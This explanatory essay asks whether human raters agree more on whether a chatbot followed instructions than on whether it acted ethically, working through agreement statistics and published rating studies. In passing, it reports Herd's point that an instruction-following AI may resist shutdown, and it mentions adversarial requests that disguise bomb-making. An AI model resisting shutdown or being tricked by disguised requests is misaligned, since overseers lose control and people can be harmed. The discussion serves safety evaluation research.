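# Do Raters Agree More on Whether an AI Followed Instructions Than on Whether It Acted Ethically?

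## Two questions put to raters, and how their agreement is measured

Companies that build AI chatbots, and researchers who study them, pay people to grade the chatbots' responses. Developers train new models on some of these grades and use others to judge how finished models behave. The questions raters answer vary a good deal between projects, but most ask either whether the response did what the request asked or whether it was harmful, unfair or morally unacceptable.

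Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a friendly email of under 120 words telling a tenant that her rent will go up by 15% next month, without mentioning her right to challenge the increase. The chatbot writes a cheerful 96-word email that gives the new rent and doesn't mention that right.

The first question is whether the response did what the landlord asked. Raters can check the length, the figure and the omission, and a short computer program could count the words. They may disagree about whether the letter is "friendly", but most will answer yes. The second question is whether the response was acceptable. One rater sees an ordinary business letter with nothing false in it, while another sees an AI helping a landlord keep a tenant from learning about a legal protection. Both have read the same 96-word response, and neither has made an error that a supervisor could identify.

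Raters make an instruction-following judgment when they decide whether a response did what the request asked, and an ethical judgment when they decide whether it is harmful, unfair or morally unacceptable. Most people would expect raters to agree more on instructions than on ethics. Whether this is true matters because people who work on AI safety disagree over whether a very capable system should aim to follow instructions or to act ethically.

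### Why instructions might be the easier target

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) argues for building AGI that follows instructions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. A value-aligned AGI would act on what is good, or on what people value. Herd's main objection to value alignment is that nobody knows how to specify human values precisely and stably enough to give them to an autonomous machine. An AI that follows instructions doesn't need such a specification. The people in charge can work out what they want as they go, and they can tell the system to stop.

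Herd models instruction-following on a good employee. When first asked to prepare a report, this employee confirms which report is wanted, where the information will come from and when it will be ready. When told to raise sales of one product, the employee does not do it by reducing sales of another. Even when sure that the boss badly needs a holiday, the employee asks before clearing the boss's calendar. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check". It requires much more than literal obedience, so anyone who grades such an employee has to judge what the boss meant as well as what the boss said.

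The aim has an older name, intent alignment. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Paul Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Christiano separated this from the problem of working out which thing is right. He also wrote that "what the operator wants" is even more troublesome than "trying", and that pinning it down is part of the problem. So the side that is supposed to be easy has had an open question in it from the start. His definition also concerns motives. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned, on his account, if the assistant was trying to get what that person wanted, but raters see only what the assistant bought.

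Herd's 2025 post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, lists four problems. First, an AI that cares only about its latest instruction has a reason to resist being switched off before it finishes. Second, somebody has to decide whose instructions count, and clever users can trick current models into obeying them. Third, humans, perhaps a great many of them, would control very powerful systems. Fourth, developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and combining this with training for instruction-following may have unpredictable effects. Herd concluded that instruction-following is a harder target than he had thought but still probably easier than full value alignment. Because developers train for both instruction-following and refusal, they already need raters to answer both questions about the landlord's email.

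### From agreement to oversight

Herd's argument is about specification and control and does not rely on data from raters. But such data can test the related claim that people can check an operator's intentions more easily than they can check human values. Inferring this claim from rater agreement takes four steps.

1. Raters who work separately mostly give the same verdict on whether a response followed its instruction. They match less often on whether a response was ethical.
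2. People who match that often without consulting each other must be tracking something outside themselves, a fact about the request and the response.
3. A fact that raters can track is a fact that a developer can check, by hiring more raters or by building an automatic grader that imitates them.
4. A dependable check supplies both a training signal and a means of oversight. Developers can therefore train an AI to follow instructions, and catch it when it does not, more surely than they can with ethics.

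Agreement between raters is weaker evidence that they are right than it looks, because people can give the same answer for bad reasons. Measurement theory separates reliability, which is whether raters give the same answer, from validity, which is whether the answer is right. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams. They warn that raters can agree while all of them misread the concept, share a flawed assumption, or misinterpret an ambiguous guideline in the same way. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, adds that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement by themselves.

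One of the ten interviews shows how this happens. A team labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotyping found it hard to work sentence by sentence because speakers kept interrupting one another. To raise agreement, the team switched to longer stretches of text, which made the labels more reliable but somewhat less valid. If a lawyer repeated the same insinuation five times in one exchange, the labels now recorded it once, although a jury may well give more weight to something it hears five times.

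The landlord's email could go wrong in the same way. The request is underspecified, meaning its wording allows more than one reasonable reading. Every rater might take "next month" to mean the first of the coming month, while the landlord meant a month from the day of the notice. The raters would then agree perfectly that the response followed the instruction, but they would all be wrong about what the landlord wanted.

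Low agreement can mislead too. Harvey and colleagues name five sources of trouble in labels, and a rater's personal values are only one of them. Raters also break the guidelines by mistake, receive guidelines too vague to settle the case, face items that lack the information they need, or are the wrong people to ask. Low agreement on harm may therefore reflect vague guidelines or tired raters. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Harvey and colleagues note that, of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 56 reported whether raters agreed with their own earlier labels. Without that check, researchers can't tell how much of the apparent disagreement over ethics comes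 from individual raters being inconsistent.

The comparison between the two questions is flawed because they also differ in how many people's wishes count. The instruction question concerns only the landlord, who wrote the request and knows what it meant, so a rater in doubt could in principle ask. The ethical question, as studies usually put it, concerns everyone. Raters have to say whether the email is acceptable in general, and each brings a different standard. Part of any gap in agreement may therefore come from the number of people considered, and have little to do with the difference between instructions and ethics.

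Raters might agree more on the ethics question if it gave them a single standard to apply, such as whether the email breaks the written code of one particular housing association. They might agree less on the instruction question if they had to judge whether an assistant did what a quarrelling family of five wanted. Herd asks how an AI should settle such conflicts when authority rests with a group. A fair test would compare one person's request with one person's ethics, or a group's requests with a group's ethics.

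### Counting agreement

Researchers have several ways to turn a pile of labels into one number, and the choice among them can reverse a comparison.

Raw agreement, or percentage agreement, is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to compute and understand, but two raters can agree without reading the responses. For example, if nearly every response in a batch is harmless, two raters who mark everything "safe" will agree on every item.

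Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, takes away the agreement that chance would supply:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is raw agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their own overall proportions of labels but assigned them at random. With two labels, and raters who say "safe" on shares p₁ and p₂ of the items, E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

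Cohen's kappa handles two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles more, provided that every item gets the same number of labels. Fleiss' kappa takes the share of rater pairs whose labels match on each item and averages it over the items. It computes chance agreement from how often all the raters together used each label. Counting pairs gives lower figures than counting majorities. When four raters out of five say "safe", the majority is 80%, but only six of the ten possible pairs match, so the item contributes 60%. Two studies with identical labels could therefore report quite different agreement if one counts pairs and the other counts majorities.

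Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits large projects where each person sees only some of the items. It also works on ordered scales. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, for example, a study can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. When two raters label every item, alpha is very close to Cohen's kappa. James describes the two as mathematically equivalent in this case, but they differ slightly because alpha pools the two raters' proportions and corrects for small samples.

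Gwet's AC1 exists because kappa behaves oddly when nearly all items fall into one category. The statistician Kilem Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a table of 125 cases on which two raters match 94.4% of the time. Scott's pi, the two-rater statistic that Fleiss extended, scores them at about −0.03, a little worse than chance. AC1 keeps the shape of the formula for kappa and replaces the chance term:

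AC1 = (A − E) / (1 − E), with E = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of "safe" labels, averaged over the two raters. Gwet reasons that two raters can match by luck only on an item where at least one of them is guessing. On such an item their labels coincide half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so he estimates it from the spread of the labels. A rater who guessed at everything would split the items evenly, and the quantity 4p(1 − p) equals 1 for an even split and falls towards 0 as one label takes over. Half of that quantity is the chance term. A sister statistic, AC2, gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales.

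### One worked example

Two raters read the same 1,000 responses. Both say "safe" on 930 and both say "unsafe" on 20. They disagree on the remaining 50, with each rater saying "unsafe" on 25 of them. Each rater therefore says "safe" 955 times and "unsafe" 45 times, and raw agreement is 95%.

For kappa, chance agreement is 0.955² + 0.045², or 0.914, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.42. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.955 × 0.045, or 0.086, so AC1 is (0.95 − 0.086) / (1 − 0.086), or about 0.95.

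If both raters instead label 475 responses "safe" and another 475 "unsafe", and again differ on 50, raw agreement is still 95%. Chance agreement is 0.5 under either formula, so kappa and AC1 are both 0.90.

| Two raters, 1,000 responses | Both "safe" | Both "unsafe" | Differ | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe batch | 930 | 20 | 50 | 95% | 0.42 | 0.95 |
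| Evenly split batch | 475 | 475 | 50 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both raters guess, saying "safe" 95.5% of the time | 912 | 2 | 86 | 91% | 0.00 | 0.91 |

The raters made mistakes equally often in the first two batches, but kappa was less than half as high in one of them because unsafe responses were rare there. Gwet shows algebraically that if two raters' accuracy is fixed and they recognise safe and unsafe items equally well, their kappa is highest when the two kinds are equally common. It falls to 0 as either kind disappears, so even excellent raters can have a low kappa on a skewed batch.

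AC1 can be high even when raters are guessing, though. The last row of the table describes two people who never read the responses and say "safe" at random 95.5% of the time, yet their AC1 is 0.91. Gwet's model assumes that a guessing rater picks each label half the time. He acknowledges that this may not always hold, and it seems doubtful for a bored rater who has learned that almost everything is safe. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to the growing habit of replacing kappa with AC1 and criticising researchers who stay with kappa.

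Which number to look at depends partly on what the labels are for. In the mostly safe batch, when one rater flags a response as unsafe, the other also flags it in 20 cases out of 45, or 44%. A developer who wants raters to catch dangerous output should worry about that low agreement, which kappa reflects and AC1 does not. If the question is only how often two raters would sort an ordinary response the same way, 95% is a fair answer.

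The effect is common in published work. Gwet (2002), in *Kappa statistic is not satisfactory*, gives two tables in which raters agreed on 85 of 100 subjects, but kappa is 0.70 for one table and 0.32 for the other. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) studies AI agents that diagnose software failures. Two reviewers accepted or rejected labels, agreeing on 97.4% of one set with a kappa of 0.59 and on 97.2% of another with a kappa of 0.53. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media posts about harm from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one rater gave every item the same verdict, although raw agreement and AC1 stayed high.

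Chance-corrected agreement scores can drop even when graders match nearly all the time, if almost every answer is the same. Safety data are especially prone to this. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' responses, including whether the AI refused the request. In some settings almost every answer is "no", so the paper reports raw agreement alongside two chance-corrected scores, Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa.

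Kappa is also unstable when a batch is skewed. In the worked example, only 70 of the 1,000 responses got an "unsafe" rating from any rater. Moving ten responses from "both safe" to "both unsafe" raises kappa from 0.42 to 0.52 and leaves raw agreement unchanged. James therefore wants every agreement score published with a confidence interval, the range in which the true value probably lies. Verbal grades don't help either. Many papers still use a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.42 counts as "moderate" and 0.90 as "almost perfect". The raters in the first two rows of the table would get both labels.

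### Following the instruction and being the better response

In much of the data that developers collect, raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. This preference judgment is easy to mistake for a judgment of whether the AI followed the instruction, but it doesn't directly measure that or whether the AI acted ethically.

A user might ask for an email to a landlord in under 120 words and get two drafts. One is warm and well written but runs to 140 words, while the other keeps to the limit but sounds cold and official. Raters can reasonably prefer the longer one, because sensible people weigh length against tone differently. One label can therefore reflect several considerations, as the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large open collection of such choices, show. Raters may reject both responses if neither follows the instructions or gives a correct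 answer. If both broadly do what the request asked and contain no critical error, the rater has to pick a winner, and can base that choice on anything that makes one response better overall.

For *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 419 pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often while sounding more polished. Expert raters agreed on 94% of the pairs. Zeng and colleagues compared this with the 66% and 63% reported for AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench, two well-known preference collections from the same year. Coin-flipping would give 50%. If each option was right about half the time, the three percentages correspond to kappas of roughly 0.88, 0.32 and 0.26.

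The gap is large, but the 94% is partly a result of selection. Zeng and colleagues examined every pair by hand and rewrote or discarded those in which neither response was objectively better at following the instruction, so their figure measures how well experts agree on clear cases.

Newer work shows the same gap and the same filtering. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of automatic graders, has people judge each response against each separate requirement of the instruction and builds its pairs from those verdicts. Raters then remove ambiguous pairs, including those where the response that follows the instruction less well has the better style or writing. Two raters check each remaining pair, and the benchmark keeps only the pairs they agree on. About 71% of the data remained. Because this filtering guarantees complete agreement in the published set, the 29% that was dropped is more informative.

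*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the same two people answered both kinds of question. The study concerns AI agents that look for information the user never mentioned. When the raters judged whether a candidate question reaches a need that the request does not state, they agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. When they judged which of two candidate questions was the better move, they agreed on 68% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.24. Neither task is strictly an instruction-following judgment, and two raters are very few. But because the raters and the subject matter were the same, the drop must come from the question or the form of the answer.

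Levy's raters answered yes or no in one task and chose between two options in the other, and the answer format itself affects agreement. Xu and Jurgens report that raters disagree more on fine-grained scales than on two-way labels, and that ratings of single responses and choices between pairs capture related but distinct judgments. A study that asks for a yes or no on instructions and a score from 1 to 7 on harm is therefore biased toward finding less agreement on ethics, whatever responses the raters read.

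Figures from different studies can therefore be compared only when the statistic, the answer format and the mix of items are alike. For example, raters with a kappa of 0.42 on the safety of everyday responses may have agreed 95% of the time, like those in the table. Their raw agreement would then be about the same as the experts' 94% on hand-picked instruction pairs, even though 0.42 looks much lower.

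## Studies that asked the same raters about both

A direct comparison would ask the same people both questions about the same responses, in the same answer format. Few studies come close, and those that do almost always ask whether the AI refused or which of two responses is more helpful, not whether a response did what the request asked. Refusal and helpfulness are only loose proxies for instruction-following. But these studies mostly use the same raters for both questions, so differences in how careful the raters were usually can't explain a gap in agreement.

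### Refusal and harm as yes-or-no questions

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, built a tool that detects harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals in conversations with chatbots. They needed human labels to test it, so they had three people read each of 1,725 requests along with an AI's response and answer three questions:

- Is the request harmful, so that an AI should not answer it?
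- Is the response a refusal?
- Is the response harmful, so that an AI should not provide it?

Raters could answer yes, no or "unsure". Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for the harmfulness of the request and 0.50 for the harmfulness of the response.

Part of this gap probably comes from the instructions given to raters. For refusal, Rao and colleagues gave them a list of nine kinds of response, of which three count as refusals and six don't. The list settles awkward cases in advance. For example, a chatbot that declines and then gives the answer anyway has not refused, but one that answers half the request and declines the other half has. For harm, raters got four broad categories, such as misinformation and malicious uses, and a fifth that asked them to use their best judgment about anything harmful "by common sense". This left them more to decide for themselves, and so more room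 to disagree.

The mix of items matters too, because kappa falls when one answer is much more common than the other. By majority verdict, about 17% of the responses were harmful, 34% were refusals, and 46% of the requests were harmful. With these shares, anyone can work backwards from kappa to raw agreement by rearranging the formula:

A = E + κ(1 − E)

For harmful responses, the agreement expected by chance (E) is 0.17² + 0.83², or 0.72, so the actual agreement (A) is 0.72 + 0.50 × 0.28, or 86%. The same calculation gives 88% for refusals. The raters therefore agreed nearly as often on whether a response was harmful as on whether it was a refusal. Most of the gap between the chance-corrected scores, 0.50 for harm and 0.72 for refusal, exists because harmful responses were rare.

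These are estimates, and the true gap may be wider because individual raters may have chosen "harmful" more often than the majority did. If they chose it a quarter of the time, raw agreement on harm would be about 81%. Rao and colleagues also compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 with the majority label from human raters on 500 items from their training data. They matched on 95% of refusal labels but only 82% of response-harm labels, though GPT-4's errors may account for some of that shortfall.

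In a newer dataset, the skew is in the refusal labels instead. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic language models on harmful requests, and raters labelled 1,440 responses for both safety and refusal. Raw agreement was higher on refusal (90.8%, against 85.8% on safety), but kappa was higher on safety (0.71, against 0.67 on refusal). If each question had two possible answers, these figures imply that about 83% of the refusal labels were the same answer, while the safety labels split roughly 55 to 45.

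| Study and question | Share of the commoner answer | Kappa | Raw agreement | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues: refusal | 66% | 0.72 | ≈88% | ≈0.77 |
| Rao and colleagues: harmful response | 83% | 0.50 | ≈86% | ≈0.80 |
| Rao and colleagues: harmful request | 54% | 0.55 | ≈78% | ≈0.56 |
| Abdelnasser and colleagues: refusal | ≈83% | 0.67 | 91% | ≈0.87 |
| Abdelnasser and colleagues: safe response | ≈55% | 0.71 | 86% | ≈0.72 |

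The values marked ≈ are calculated from the published figures and leave out any "unsure" answers. In both studies, raw agreement was higher on refusal than on response harm, by about two and five percentage points. Kappa and AC1 rank the two questions in opposite orders in both studies, so a researcher could support either conclusion by choosing the statistic.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of AI safety across languages, found a similar pattern at a much higher level of agreement. Two people labelled 185 responses to harmful requests and agreed on whether the AI had refused in 183 of them, a kappa of 0.946. The study also compared two LLM judges with the final human labels. One judge matched those labels on 182 responses for refusal and 178 for whether the AI had given unsafe help, and the other matched them on 183 and 177. Agreement was about three percentage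 points lower for unsafe help, but kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.78 for the first judge and from 0.95 to 0.76 for the second.

The gap in the table that holds up best is between agreement on refusal and agreement on whether the request was harmful. Harmful and harmless requests were almost equally common, so skew can't explain the lower kappa for harmfulness, and raw agreement was also about ten points lower than on refusal. But Rao and colleagues used 796 adversarial requests, written to hide what the user wants. One example in the raters' instructions is a request for the principles behind explosive devices, with the bomb renamed a "harmless pressure vessel". Two raters with identical views about bombs could disagree about that request because they disagree about what the user wants. Some of the disagreement about harm may be disagreement about intent, which is supposed to be easier to judge,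 so the gap doesn't show that raters lack shared values.

Refusals are not always easy to label either. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 raters scored how harmful responses were on a five-point scale, with a separate level 0 for standard refusals. Agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.799), but raters most often disagreed over whether a response was a complete refusal (level 0) or a harmless answer that engaged with the request (level 1). Refusals come in many forms, and they may be easier to label when raters have a list like the one Rao and colleagues supplied.

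In the same study, agreement depended a lot on which model's responses people were reading. On the same scale, alpha was 0.818 for GPT-4o's responses and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. This difference is larger than the difference in alpha between refusal and harm in the 2024 data.

### Ranking answers instead of labelling them

In *BEAVERTAILS*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had one team of about 70 raters judge answers to a set of provocative questions, with several answers to each question from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Raters first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism, and called it safe only if it was free of all 14. An average of 3.34 people labelled each question-answer pair. Raters then ranked the answers to each question twice, once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness.

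Ji and colleagues' question about helpfulness was unusually close to asking whether the AI followed instructions. They told raters to ignore safety, correctness, law and morality and judge only whether the answer gave the questioner what they wanted. Under these instructions, if someone asked for a plan to commit a crime, a more detailed and workable plan counted as more helpful.

Raters agreed on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, 62.39% of the helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of the harmlessness preferences. The two sets of preferences were both rankings, and agreement on them differed by only about one and a half points. Agreement on the safety labels was about 19 points higher than on the helpfulness preferences, but that gap may partly reflect the difference in format rather than greater agreement about ethics than about whether an answer did its job.

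Changing the format while still asking about harm moved agreement by 21 points. Correcting for chance doesn't change this much. About 45% of the answers were safe, so two raters guessing in those proportions would agree on roughly 51% of the labels. If two raters ranking a pair of answers would agree half the time by chance, and the published rates are the share of rater pairs that agreed, the three rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.63, 0.25 and 0.22.

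Ranking two answers is harder than labeling each one safe or unsafe. Suppose two answers both explain how to pick pockets, but one adds an extra tip and the other ends with a vague warning. Two raters can easily agree that both are unsafe. To rank them, they have to decide whether the warning makes up for the rest, and Ji and colleagues told their raters that exact ties should be very rare. A yes-or-no label also hides differences of degree, since a rater who finds an answer slightly unsafe and one who finds it appalling will both mark it "unsafe".

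The near-tie in agreement between the two rankings is a little misleading, however. Raters in the second stage could see the safety labels from the first and had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. This rule settled many harmlessness comparisons in advance, which should have raised agreement. Agreement on harmlessness was still slightly lower than agreement on helpfulness, which had no such rule. Raters probably agreed less about harmlessness than about helpfulness on the comparisons they had to judge for themselves.

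Training also partly explains the 81.68% agreement. The company that supplied the raters chose them from a pool of about 200, and each had to match the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test. In the first two weeks, raters judged safety and ranked answers in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers about what counted as harmless, including whether a wrong answer is a harmful one and how an AI should handle gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. Ji and colleagues then split the judgment into the 14 categories, which raised agreement in their quality checks by about 15%. So raters who agree on the safe-or-unsafe label may mainly be applying the research team's definition of harm.

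A much smaller study, *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), used the same format for both questions. The researchers trained models to give more useful answers to sensitive requests without becoming less safe. To check their LLM judge, they hired three raters for each of 50 pairs of responses and asked which response was more helpful and which was more harmless, with ties allowed. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.48. They give no exact figure for harmlessness, but they star kappas above 0.4 and harmlessness has no star, so its kappa was presumably 0.4 or lower.

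Ties likely explain why the human raters had a lower kappa on harmlessness than on helpfulness, even though the LLM judge matched the human majority more often on harmlessness (81.6%) than on helpfulness (75.5%). In the main experiments, the judge declared a tie on harmlessness in 90.6% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and the test set. If the human raters also saw mostly ties, their kappa would be low even though they usually gave the same answer. With only 50 pairs, a few different verdicts could change these results.

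### When almost every response is safe

In Meta's 2023 tests of its Llama 2 chatbots, raters agreed much more on safety than on helpfulness. Three raters judged each item in both tests, though the tests used different prompts. For helpfulness, raters compared responses from two models on a seven-point scale, and agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. For safety, they scored single responses on a five-point scale, and AC2 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, averaging 0.92 for the Llama 2 chatbots.

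The average of 0.92 is weak evidence that raters share a view of harm. Raters found safety violations in only about 4% of the responses from one of the Llama 2 chatbots. When violations are this rare, raters who guess can reach an AC1 of about 0.91, though AC1 is not the same measure as the AC2 on a five-point scale used here. Agreement was lower on batches with many violations, such as those from a model called Vicuna.

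Skew doesn't explain the whole gap, because the lowest agreement on safety, 0.70, is still well above the highest on helpfulness. The two tasks also differed in format. Raters judged safety one response at a time and helpfulness by comparing responses, and the same change in format lowered agreement by 21 points among the raters hired by Ji and colleagues. Raters agreed least on helpfulness when the two models were about equally good, so that they were looking for small differences. The safety scale also partly measured helpfulness, since its top three scores all meant "no violation" and differed only in how helpful or otherwise flawed the response was.

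Raters of Chameleon, a 2024 Meta model that handles both text and images, were almost unanimous on whether responses contained objectionable content, but agreed less on whether responses fulfilled the task. Task fulfilment is a fairly direct measure of instruction-following. But it is easier to agree about objectionable content because nearly every answer is "no", while task fulfilment varies much more from one response to the next.

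*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) avoids some of this trouble by reporting three agreement statistics for the same labels. Raters scored the harmfulness of responses from eight model releases on a five-point scale. For some responses, AC2 was high while Krippendorff's alpha was low and exact agreement was only moderate. The study's explanation is that AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. Readers would have a better idea of how much Meta's raters agreed about the unsafe responses if Meta had published alpha alongside its AC2 of 0.92.

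### Agreement on one criterion at a time

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes MultiPref, an open collection of about 10,000 pairs of responses. Two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports poor agreement on overall preference, with a score of 0.268 on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

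Having raters score responses on separate criteria doesn't remove the disagreement between them. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied a rule to each rater's own scores, choosing the response that was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 2,707 comparisons, the rule contradicted that rater's overall choice only 16 times (0.6%). When they replaced the rater's scores with the average of the other three raters' scores and changed nothing else, the rule contradicted the rater's choice 780 times (28.8%). Using the scores of just one other rater gave much the same result. All four raters gave matching verdicts on all three criteria for only 73 pairs.

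Raters are very consistent with themselves but much less consistent with one another. Because the swap replaces all three criteria at once, it can't show whether helpfulness or harmlessness causes more of the disagreement.

Another explanation for the 0.6% is that raters may pick a favourite first and then fill in the criteria to match. Pan and colleagues also analysed HUMAINE, a collection in which people compare AI models on task performance, communication style, interaction, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety". The ethics rating went against all three others in only 238 of 30,425 comparisons, or less than 1%. In 78% of comparisons, one response was rated at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one.

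Good models may simply be good at everything. But if an overall impression influences every answer, the same raters' ratings of the task and of ethics will look more alike than those of two separate groups would. Rao and colleagues seem to have had a similar worry, since they told raters to judge how harmful a response was without letting the request affect their answer.

*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how AI models respond to people in crisis, shows another way that criteria can mislead. Three raters marked each criterion as met or not met, giving 2,908 judgments in all, and were unanimous on 75%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.640 over the whole set but 0.434 when the researchers calculated it separately for each dimension of the test and averaged the results.

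Kappa dropped when each dimension was scored separately because the dimensions had very different typical answers. Raters marked criteria about disclaimers as met 5% of the time and criteria about moralising as met 90% of the time. Two raters who knew only these rates would still agree beyond chance on a pooled kappa, because "met" and "not met" are both common in the set as a whole. Scoring each dimension separately removes this effect, but skew within each dimension lowers the separate scores. *DistressBench* attributes most of the drop to this skew and little of it to confusion among raters. A study that pools dozens of checks on instructions and ethics into one kappa will have the same problem, so that figure can't show which kind of check raters agree on more.

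### What refusal and helpfulness leave out

A refusal label records whether the AI tried to do the task, not whether it succeeded. A chatbot that gave the landlord 300 cold words explaining the tenant's right to challenge the increase would have got the length, the tone and what to leave out wrong. Under Rao and colleagues' definitions, it would still count as having complied, because a poor attempt with no sign of declining is not a refusal. Their example is a chatbot that answers a question about making a bomb with instructions for a bath bomb.

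*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Models that refused up to 69% of the prompts in English refused as few as 0% in Yoruba because they had not understood them. With only a refusal label, those responses would have counted as compliance. Two native speakers of each language therefore gave every response three yes-or-no labels, for whether it was harmful, whether it engaged with the prompt regardless of harm, and whether the model had understood the prompt.

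Helpfulness has a different problem as a measure of instruction following, because a response can be helpful by answering a question the user didn't ask. Manoranjan and colleagues train models to look for a legitimate need behind a harmful-sounding request. When someone asked about the process for "terminating people I don't like", one of their models declined and then explained how to dismiss employees lawfully. A rater could reasonably call that more helpful than a refusal alone without believing that the model had done what the user asked.

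These two proxies probably err in opposite directions. Raters probably agree more on whether an AI refused than on whether it followed instructions, because they can spot a refusal without checking the details of the request. They probably agree less on which of two responses is more helpful, because that choice involves taste and fine distinctions.

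## Human ratings of whether an instruction was followed

When researchers ask raters about instructions more directly, agreement ranges from nearly unanimous to little better than chance. It mostly varies with how much the request spells out. A rater barely needs to read the request to see whether the AI attempted the task, and needs only one line of it to check a word limit. But to judge an answer to "What book should I read next?", a rater has to imagine the person who asked.

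### Refusing and complying

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tests whether chatbots stop refusing harmful requests when engineers compress a model's internal record of the conversation to save memory. To check the study's automatic labels, two raters sorted 200 responses into "refuse" and "comply" without knowing which model had written each one or whether its record was compressed. They agreed on 95% of the responses (kappa = 0.89). About a third of the responses counted as compliance, so neither answer was rare enough to distort kappa.

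In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) got nearly the same result from a larger sample. They tested whether AI models help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data, and had three people label 1,000 responses. Fleiss' kappa was 0.878, and kappas for pairs of raters ranged from 0.852 to 0.894.

Both figures are well above the 0.72 that Rao and colleagues reported for refusal in 2024. The raters and their rules probably explain some of the difference. Xu and colleagues used two raters from their own research team, who had also written one of the study's sets of prompts. Their rules covered awkward cases in advance, counting any usable harmful help as compliance, even after a warning, and garbled text as refusal.

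Such rules make labels more consistent but change what the labels mean. A model that produces nonsense hasn't declined anything, which is why Anyanwu and colleagues gave their raters a separate label for responses that misunderstood the prompt. Applying a rule about harmful help also requires some idea of what is harmful, so these raters were making a partly ethical judgment, and they still agreed.

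Meguimtsop and colleagues had already sorted their prompts into misconduct and legitimate requests, so their raters only had to decide whether the response helped. Three raters also checked whether the legitimate prompts were harmless, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.894. AC1 stays high when nearly every answer is the same, and nearly every answer here was "harmless" if the researchers had sorted the prompts correctly, so this figure may not be comparable to the 0.878 on refusal.

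### Checking stated requirements

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) assesses how well an AI did a task by splitting each instruction into separate requirements. One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response was "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It has two grammatical sentences, but it fails the letter requirement because "near", "lone" and "tree" contain an "e".

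Three raters marked each requirement in a shared tenth of the collection as met, partly met or not met, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.877. In the whole collection, 85% of the final labels were "met". If the shared tenth had the same mix of labels, this kappa means that two raters gave the same label about 97% of the time.

That shared part had only about 14 instructions and 65 requirements, so any two raters differed on about two requirements. Two more disagreements per pair of raters would have lowered kappa to about 0.76. The researchers had also left out types of task that tend to depend on cultural knowledge missing from the prompt, and few of the requirements concerned style, so raters should agree about the rest.

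In *FollowBench* (2023), three experts read 100 responses and judged whether each one satisfied every constraint in its request, which had up to five. The experts agreed 85% of the time. The sample contained only cases that a program could not check.

Some of the drop from 97% to 85% may occur because each request gives raters several constraints to disagree about. If two raters agreed on each constraint 97% of the time and their disagreements were unrelated, they would agree on all five constraints in a request only 86% of the time. They would agree on the overall verdict slightly more often, because a disagreement about one constraint doesn't affect the verdict if both raters think the response failed another.

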